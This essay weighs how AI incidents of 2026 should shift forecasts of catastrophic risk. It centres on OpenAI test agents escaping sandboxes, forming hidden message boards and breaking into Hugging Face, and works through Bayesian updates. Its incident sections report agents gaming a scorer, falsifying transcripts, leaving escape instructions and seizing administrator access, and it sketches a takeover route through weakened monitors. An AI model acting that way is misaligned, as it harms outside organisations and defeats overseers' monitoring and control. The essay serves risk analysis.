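# Whether AI incidents should change forecasts of catastrophic AI risk

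## What is being forecast, and what counts as an incident

A forecast of catastrophic AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause harm on a very large scale, usually by a stated date. Forecasters had little to go on except argument, analogy and laboratory tests until 2025 and 2026, when criminals and a Chinese state hacking group used AI systems to carry out serious cyberattacks. In the same period, AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement, broke out of their developers' test environments. The best-known case was in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

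Observers drew very different conclusions. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the agents had followed their instructions in a way nobody wanted, and that this is "how misalignment was always going to work". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Security specialists mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, according to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), listed three ways the episode might change someone's mind, two of which were reasons to worry less.

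Some of this disagreement is about the facts of the attack. Much of it arises because people mean different outcomes by "risk" and had different estimates before the attack.

### Three levels of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The survey had two thresholds for harm from AI. The lower was an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The higher was a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years, or more than 800 million people at the present population. The median expert gave the first outcome a 62% chance by 2050. For the second, the median expert's forecast by the same year was 1%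 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

Existential catastrophe, the most severe of the three, means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It differs from a global catastrophe in permanence as well as size. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors might rebuild. People could also lose control over their future for good without mass deaths at the outset, and a forecast defined by a death toll would not count it.

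"Catastrophic" has no fixed place on this scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another expert survey, used it for outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, like the collapse of democratic norms. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would meet that standard and the Forecasting Research Institute's lower threshold, but would contribute nothing towards the higher one. The difference in definitions partly explains why MIT's experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations carry on as they are, while the institute's median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by then at 1% or less.

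A single event can therefore be strong evidence about one level and weak evidence about another. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute most often expected the lower threshold to be reached through errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or through cyberattacks. The July intrusion is close to the second. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system ran the entire attack and reached internal datasets and several credentials, though the company found no tampering with its public models. Much of the difference between this intrusion and one that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is the scale of the attack and whether the target is something like a hospital network or a payment system.

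Extinction or permanent loss of control would require much more. In one route Cotra sketches, agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and keep it running. They weaken the security systems that would find it and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to these systems until they control its operations. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on them enough for the agents to seize physical power. The July attack is direct evidence about the early steps but tells us very little about the last. Cotra considers it strong evidence about takeover because she thinks the later steps could plausibly follow from the early ones. She wrote that, compared with the cheating by AI systems that was publicly known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to takeover. Someone who doubts the later steps could accept all the facts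 she reports and still see the attack mainly as evidence about hacking.

An incident can also be indirect evidence about the higher levels, by changing how fast someone expects AI to progress. Suppose someone accepts the median expert's figures for a global catastrophe by 2050, 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and for simplicity treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If they think the two are equally likely, their overall estimate is 3%. If an incident persuades them that rapid progress is 70% likely, their estimate rises to 3.8%, even if they learn nothing from it about whether AI systems share their developers' aims. Cowen's one reason for greater worry, that the attack came sooner than he might have expected, can raise an estimate in this way.

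### Incidents and their kinds

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or did something its developer or user had not authorised, even if no one was hurt. Official definitions are often narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD's definition requires actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is also based on harm that has occurred.

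California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, falls between the two. Three of its four categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or some other realised harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour. New York has adopted the same definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the fourth category looks likely to fit it. Lawyers could still argue over whether a test of hacking skill is an evaluation designed to produce deception.

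The number of incidents also depends on how they are defined. By Cotra's account, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and someone counting carelessly could record hundreds of failures. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a rule for the AI Incident Database that prevents this. Under the rule, an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident is a "variant" of it. The paper also separates incidents from "issues", which are harms that have yet to occur or come to light. This follows computer security, which distinguishes a known flaw in web server software from the exposure of somebody's private data through that flaw. By the same logic, a laboratory's finding that a model could escape its test environment is an issue, and an actual escape is an incident.

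Incidents also differ in who intends the harm. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group known as GTG-1002 had used the company's model Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful hacking operations. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) counts this case among the neglected signals of that period.

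An accident is harm that nobody intended and that follows from error, bad design or carelessness. A heritage project in Bengaluru lost about 15% of its records when Claude, while clearing a software cache, generated a command with a quoting mistake that began deleting files, as The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future* relates. (Aviation authorities use the word differently: for them an accident is an event with injury, death or sufficient damage, and an incident is anything milder.)

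Misalignment means that an AI system pursues an aim its developers did not intend, but people dispute how much the term implies. OpenAI described its agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", yet the agents were trying to score well on the test they had been given. Alexander considers this the classic case of misalignment. In the field's best-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips, and it too is only following its instructions. According to The Indian Express, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people could still intervene and that there is little evidence so far of agents with persistent goals of their own. The newspaper argues that a stronger claim of lost control would require agents that pursue such goals, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly defeat controls meant to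 contain them.

The attack is good evidence that capable agents will take seriously harmful and unauthorised routes to an assigned goal. It is much weaker evidence that they hold lasting aims of their own. Some of what Cotra reports fits poorly with the view that the agents were only pursuing their assigned goals, because they gave up their own runs to help the group even when this did not help their own task. Alexander, though alarmed, repeats the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between AI that misbehaves and AI that is truly rogue, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. He places the July attack in the first group.

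This is compatible with calling the attack a security failure, because misalignment concerns why the agents tried to get out, not why nothing stopped them. A single incident can also combine misuse with unrequested behaviour by the system. Digital Spirits describes a breach of a Mexican water utility in which Claude did most of the technical work for the attackers. They had shown no prior interest in the utility's physical machinery, but the model identified the systems that run it and planned how to get into them.

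The attempt on that machinery failed, so the case is also a near miss, an incident that could have caused much greater harm but did not. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a smaller example, in which an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Near misses are hard to record because someone has to judge what would otherwise have happened. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

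### Broad and narrow warning shots

In its broad sense, a warning shot is any incident short of catastrophe that people take as a sign that catastrophe is possible. OpenAI and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) both applied the term to the Hugging Face attack, and neither made injury a condition for using it.

Digital Spirits leans towards a narrower sense of "warning shot", in which an incident must also get the attention of people with the power to respond. On that view GTG-1002 was only a would-be warning shot, since it led to one low-key congressional hearing and then dropped out of the news, whereas the July attack drew letters from members of Congress and fifteen state attorneys general within weeks. The narrow sense is useful for studying politics but can mislead when estimating risk. An incident's value as evidence depends on what the AI system did and under what conditions, so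 a hack that Washington ignored may be just as informative about AI capabilities as one that led to hearings.

### How evidence changes an estimate

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The update is the change from that figure to the one held afterwards. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how large the update should be. In its usual form, for a claim C and evidence E, it reads:

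P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) ÷ P(E)

The same equation holds for "not C". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

odds of C after the evidence = odds of C before × [P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not C)]

The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an attack like the one on Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening by mid-2026 in a world heading for catastrophe, and a 20% chance in a world that is not. The ratio would be 3. If the chances were 60% and 55%, it would be about 1.1, and the attack would provide almost no evidence for the claim, however dramatic it was. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the sociologist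 Charles Perrow's idea that complex technologies produce accidents almost inevitably. If that is right, we should expect such events in both safe and dangerous worlds, and the ratio should be close to 1.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a prior of 5% to 13.6%. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22. For someone who starts at 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832, the same evidence raises the odds to about 3 to 832, which is about 0.36%.

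Both people have correctly tripled their odds, but one now sees a risk of roughly one in seven and the other a risk of about one in 280. The gap has grown from about 5 percentage points to about 13. Moving the second person from their original estimate to the first person's original estimate would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 44. Several incidents could together provide that much evidence, but only if each adds new information. Three variants of one failure do not justify multiplying the odds by 3 three times.

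The ratio also depends on the claim being forecast, so one person can rightly use different ratios for the same event. Someone might assign the July attack a ratio of 3 for the Forecasting Research Institute's lower threshold and 1.1 for existential catastrophe. With priors of 62% and 5%, the first estimate rises to 83% and the second to 5.5%.

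## The agent incidents of 2026 and what is established about them

The likelihood ratio someone gives an incident depends on details such as which safeguards were running and what the agents were trying to do. An unusual amount of this detail is public for the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were behind it. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and outside investigators published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators were staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the third was a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that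 the agents had exchanged.

### How the intrusion unfolded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. In each test, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most or all of those in the attack ran on one of two models. About 95% ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model of similar size.

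The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages. Other agents found and answered such notes, and the service became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, but the on-call responders said there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The managers who handled that response did not understand the significance of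 the message board.

On 8 July agents regained internet access and set up new boards. The main one began when an agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. Early the next morning agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

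According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the main board, including the roughly 700 that joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack started, over 90% took part. The board's users were a small minority of all the agents OpenAI had launched. The investigators studied only these users, so we cannot infer from their figures what share of the other agents would have joined if they had found the board.

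At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once. The investigators think an external process probably killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Because its defenders never had to expel the full group, the episode is weak evidence about whether they could have.

### What the agents were after

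OpenAI at first explained the attack as a search for the answers to the test, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. The transcripts suggest that the agents had a slightly different aim and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of their effort went into fooling this second check.

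OpenAI's version of the test had no second check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

Tasks with no solution contributed heavily to this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board.

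Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. Many joined anyway because they reasoned that the group's research would be useful, or because they tended to help other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

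This evidence does not fit an ordinary hacker's motives well. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, found the logs puzzling because the intruder looked only at cybersecurity datasets instead of anything it could sell, according to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in the blogger Zvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. His colleague Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

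### Damage and detection

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system, and copied some private test data into public datasets. One agent drafted a change to the company's private source code, but it never reached the live service. According to the account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test.

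Two other companies were involved to a lesser extent. The agents stored tools and stolen data in a user's account at a file-hosting service that OpenAI does not name, and took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud provider. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

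OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own internal systems. They continued after Hugging Face had locked them out, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship at the time. OpenAI says the attacks did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders within about three days of the first break-in. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had exposed any OpenAI data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on its own network led it to investigate. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face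 to cancel some credentials it had found among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

The delay matters for forecasts because many arguments that AI systems will remain under control depend on people noticing misbehaviour quickly. OpenAI has monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is based on OpenAI's own retrospective trial, in which investigators already knew what to look for.

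### How far outsiders have checked the account

Hugging Face's records are the best reason to accept the main facts. The company logged more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI therefore could not have invented the intrusion, which largely answers the suspicion that the story was marketing. OpenAI may well have benefited from how it told the story, however. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors take stories of danger as evidence of power.

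The outside investigation is good evidence about how the agents behaved and reasoned, but it had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators in advance and could remove non-public information from the findings. The investigators had six days on site and could not run the prototype themselves. The transcripts were so long that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

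The agents had also tampered with the evidence by falsifying entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to practise deceiving the automated scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious examples, although more skilful tampering would have been harder to find. They saw no reasoning about deceiving human reviewers.

Nobody asked them to examine the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They also did not study the message boards of May and early June, or the attacks on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. For most of this, the public depends on OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI brought in, helped validate key findings, but only OpenAI's description of that work is public.

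Both companies have revised their accounts. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first announcement called the second model "pre-release". Some observers took this to mean that the company's next product had carried out the attack, but OpenAI later said that the model was an internal prototype. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face replaced its language about stolen answers with a softer statement about apparent connections with the test. Estimates made in July may therefore rest on details that the companies have since corrected.

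### What people still dispute

The claim that OpenAI had switched off its safeguards is partly true. The company removed the classifiers, filters that block help with hacking, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain OpenAI's commercial products. The sandbox was in place, but the agents escaped it by finding previously unknown flaws.

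Some of the sceptics in ABC News thought the outcome should have surprised nobody once the company had turned safeguards off. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, also told *TIME* that a sandbox that can connect to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Zvi answers that OpenAI had repeatedly patched its sandboxes and that models had kept finding new ways out. The dates support him to some extent, since agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after testing resumed with the repaired service. Khlaaf and Zvi can both be right, because the design was weak by a specialist's standards and the models were good enough to exploit it more than once.

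OpenAI has since tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If that preliminary result holds, the incident is weak evidence of how OpenAI's products will behave for customers. It is still evidence of how models may behave inside an AI company, where the takeover route that Cotra describes begins.

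Sol had also shown milder forms of the same behaviour outside the July tests. In one case from its safety documentation, which Zvi quotes, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running, and it copied login credentials between machines without permission. OpenAI reported that such actions were rare but more frequent than with its previous model.

It is unclear whether the prototype had received as much alignment training as a model OpenAI would release. Alignment training teaches a model to respect its developer's intentions and limits. If the prototype had received none, the attack would be weaker evidence about finished models. Wijk and colleagues understood that it was not a "helpful-only" model, which is one trained to comply with requests without the usual refusals, and that OpenAI had not built it to display dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI removed some of the context about the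 prototype's training from their report, citing intellectual property.

A missing stage of training in the prototype cannot explain what Sol's agents did. Sol was a released model, and its agents reproduced one of the break-ins and copied private data, although they might not have got as far without the prototype's discoveries, which they could read on the board. The 5% figure does not show that Sol was better behaved, because the number of Sol agents in the tests is not public.

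People also disagree about whether OpenAI had in effect rewarded the agents for cheating. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use one specified flaw in the target program and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's scorer never checked the method, so the test did reward cheating, but the agents did not know this. The habit more likely came from training. OpenAI found cases of agents earning rewards by copying hidden answers or breaking out of a task's limits, and such behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype. This supports the view that the attack grew out of a known fault in how developers train models. It does not make the fault less dangerous, since OpenAI says that every current frontier model shows some form of it.

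Commentators disagree about whether the attack succeeded. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the AI "got everything it wanted", and OpenAI's technical report also says the agents completed their objectives. The attack clearly succeeded as a break-in. But if the objective was to fool the scorer, the transcripts contradict both accounts, because the agents had found no general way to do so by 13 July. Alexander has better grounds for rejecting the story that a freely downloadable Chinese model fought off the intruder, since Hugging Face used that model to analyse its logs after the attack.

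The most serious allegations come from unnamed sources. The *Financial Times* spoke to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom said OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could lead to a runaway hacking incident. Reuters reported that agents had left instructions for escaping the company's controls, apparently for later versions of themselves, and that in earlier tests somebody had found monitoring systems disconnected. OpenAI's report partly supports these accounts, describing how agents shared ways around restrictions from May onwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The claim about disconnected monitors still relies on a single unnamed source.

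### Other incidents

The Hugging Face attack was one of at least two incidents involving OpenAI's models. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the attack, the company disclosed that it had shut down an internal deployment of another model after that model escaped its sandbox. An anonymous employee told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" but gave no count.

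Other developers have had similar trouble. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and said that Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. Dubach records OpenAI's statement that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a contractor that tests models, were separate from the July attack. The recurrence matters because a fault found in only one prototype would be much less informative than one that several developers' methods produce.

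At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed more serious cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. If the models could reach outside systems from the start, these cases are weaker evidence that models can defeat containment than the July attack is. How much the cases show about the models' aims depends on whether the models could tell that their targets were real.

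OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round restrictions on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. The direct harm appears slight, but the description comes from OpenAI. The case is mainly evidence about how well OpenAI's fixes worked, because the company had started to strengthen its defences against this kind of behaviour about two months earlier.

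| Date (2026) | System | Setting | Safeguards | Harm | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to early July | OpenAI research models | Training runs and cyber tests | Sandbox in place; staff saw early signs but let work continue | Unauthorised internet access; internal service compromised and knocked out | OpenAI; outside investigators saw one transcript from this period |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitGym cyber test | Sandbox in place; hacking filters off; reasoning monitors not running | Hugging Face servers, credentials, private code and five customer datasets accessed; smaller intrusions elsewhere | Hugging Face for the intrusion; Wijk and colleagues for the agents' conduct; OpenAI for much of the technical detail |
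| 13–19 July | OpenAI internal models | Cyber tests | As above, until OpenAI stopped the tests | Administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI only |
| From April; disclosed 30 July | Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Cyber tests | Tests misconfigured | Three organisations breached; malicious package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic, as reported by Anadolu Agency |
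| 20 September | OpenAI agent | Training run | Internet restrictions in place | Queries to an outside chatbot | OpenAI, as reported by the Press Trust of India |

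## How far one incident should move an estimate

The July attack is the best documented of these incidents, so it is a good case for working out how far one event should move an estimate. The first step is to estimate how probable the attack was under each rival explanation. The result should then change only the part of the argument for catastrophe that the explanations disagree about. Otherwise, evidence about how agents behave in a hacking test would be treated as evidence about extinction.

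### Rival explanations of the attack

Alexander's explanation starts with how developers train agents. Early language models mainly learned to predict text, in practice by imitating people, and many critics concluded that such systems had no goals that could go wrong. In Astral Codex Ten he argues that this kind of training only delayed the problem. Companies now also train models on tasks such as coding, hacking and games, and reward them for success. He expects this to give a model a drive to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general. His example of repeated action is GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

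OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supports much of this. It describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make it show a particular last-updated time. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had unrestricted privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely. The hidden message boards may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains agents to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to channels of their own. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

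The software developer Simon Willison also suspects that things went wrong mainly because OpenAI was training a new model at the time. This explanation fits the first message board, which appeared during training in May. The July attack happened during a test, so it shows habits the model had already acquired.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company's containment for the incident. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that basic engineering practice would have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful.

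Others emphasise the safeguards that OpenAI had turned off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, calls the result a kind of upper bound on how bad things could be, and takes some comfort that the system set itself no high-level goal. But he expects those safeguards to be permeable, like all those built so far, and still thinks the attack should be a wake-up call.

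The test itself may also have been at fault. Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, told Scientific American that the case illustrates misspecified goals, where the goal developers give a system differs from what they want. David Spies, whose analysis Astral Codex Ten quotes, criticises the design of ExploitGym. Its creators knew that some tasks had unintended solutions, but instead of removing these they had a language model judge afterwards whether an agent had used the intended one. Alexander goes too far in concluding that agents had to guess which solution was intended and that cheating was the only way to get a good score. The instructions named the flaw to use, and OpenAI's models had answered 700 of the 898 tasks correctly at least once. But an agent given an impossible task could only cheat, fail or give up.

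Alexander worries more that the tasks used in training have similar flaws, so that honest work fails, hacking is rewarded, and models learn to hack. The social media task is an example. Flawed tests are therefore both a rival explanation for the behaviour Alexander describes and part of its cause.

Some critics object mainly to the language. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out that the agents did not need to feel loyalty or fear death to behave as they did. It compares them to a virus, which does complex and coordinated damage to the body.

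Describing the agents without human terms changes the forecast very little. "The agents wanted to fool the scorer" can become "training had made the agents likely to keep trying new actions until one seemed to fool the scorer", which is just as worrying. An ordinary software fault would be less worrying because it usually produces the same error until someone fixes it, whereas these agents found another way onto the internet soon after OpenAI repaired its service.

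Neither Techdirt nor Thickstun claims that the attack was an ordinary software fault, and Techdirt finds some of the agents' conduct worrying. Thickstun offers the reassurance, in an Associated Press story carried by WTOP, that the abilities that let models attack computer systems also help people analyse threats and build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that people could still intervene. They are addressing whether society can cope with misbehaving agents, and they leave open why the agents misbehave.

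Most of these explanations are compatible, because Khlaaf explains how the agents could get out and Alexander explains why they tried. OpenAI's technical report combines several of them. It calls the attack an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which the tasks were impossible, the agents persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. The main disagreement is about how easily the same thing would happen without those conditions, in a model with proper alignment training, normal safeguards and tasks it can solve.

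### Shlegeris's objection

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, raised this problem before the August reports came out. In a post that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he rejected the argument that the attack shows current alignment techniques do not work. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, since the company often experiments with new models before training them that way. If so, the attack could not show that the training fails. But he would not have been very surprised if released models, which often cheat too, had done something similar. He worried that people concerned about misalignment would claim too much and look foolish when more evidence appeared.

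Alexander called this a useful reminder but replied that "so far this is just a guess". OpenAI had said only that it had turned off the hacking filters.

The technical report has since given Shlegeris some support. According to OpenAI, research work often lacks the safeguards it uses in products, including "model training". But OpenAI was describing research work in general and did not say there what training the prototype had received. Wijk and colleagues understood that the prototype was not a helpful-only model, but a model can lack alignment training without being helpful-only. The objection is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model whose agents repeated one of the break-ins.

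Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on this. Take the claim that developers' methods, including alignment training, will leave some very capable agents willing to break rules and escape human control in order to reach their goals. Suppose someone gives this claim a 40% chance. They think it equally likely that the prototype had no alignment training or the normal amount, and estimate the probability of an attack like July's in each case:

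| Prototype's alignment training | Probability of the attack if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 1.4 |
| Normal amount | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Unknown, equal chance of each | 45% | 20% | 2.25 |

If the prototype had no alignment training, the attack was fairly likely whether or not the claim is true, so it provides little evidence. If the prototype had normal training, the attack would be very surprising unless the claim is true. Someone who does not know which training it had should average the probabilities in each column and then divide one average by the other, which gives 45% over 20%, or 2.25. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 5.7 and greatly overstate the evidence.

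A ratio of 2.25 turns odds of 2 to 3 into odds of 3 to 2, so the estimate rises from 40% to 60%. OpenAI has not published how much alignment training the prototype had. On these figures, the right estimate would be 48% if OpenAI disclosed that it had none, and 87% if OpenAI disclosed that it had the normal amount.

The ratio of 10 is probably too high, because the claim is about future systems. Today's alignment training could fail and a later version could succeed, so the attack might have been fairly likely even if the claim is false. Changing the 4% in the table to 20% reduces the overall ratio to 1.6 and the final estimate to 52%.

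### From one step to the whole risk

The claim about training is only one part of an argument for catastrophe. A simple version of the argument has three steps:

1. Developers build and widely use agents that are capable of taking over (80%).
2. If so, training leaves some of these agents willing to break rules and escape human control (40%).
3. If both are true, people fail to stop the agents before the loss of control becomes permanent (30%).

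The probability of catastrophe by this route is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 9.6%. If the attack raises the probability of the middle step from 40% to 60% and does not affect the others, the probability of catastrophe rises to 14.4%.

Applying the ratio of 2.25 directly to the original 9.6% would give 19.3%, which is too high because it ignores the futures in which agents misbehave and people stop them. An attack like July's is just as likely in those futures as in the ones that end in catastrophe, so it is weaker evidence of catastrophe than of bad training. A ratio of 2.25 for the middle step is equivalent to a ratio of only about 1.6 for the whole argument.

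The size of the change also depends on a person's starting estimate. If the other two steps stay the same, the total cannot go above 24%, even if the middle step is certain. Someone who already gave that step 95% had a total of 22.8%. If they raise it to 97% because of the attack, their total becomes 23.3%, and applying the full ratio of 2.25 would bring it only to 23.5%. They may consider the attack very serious and still have almost no reason to change their forecast.

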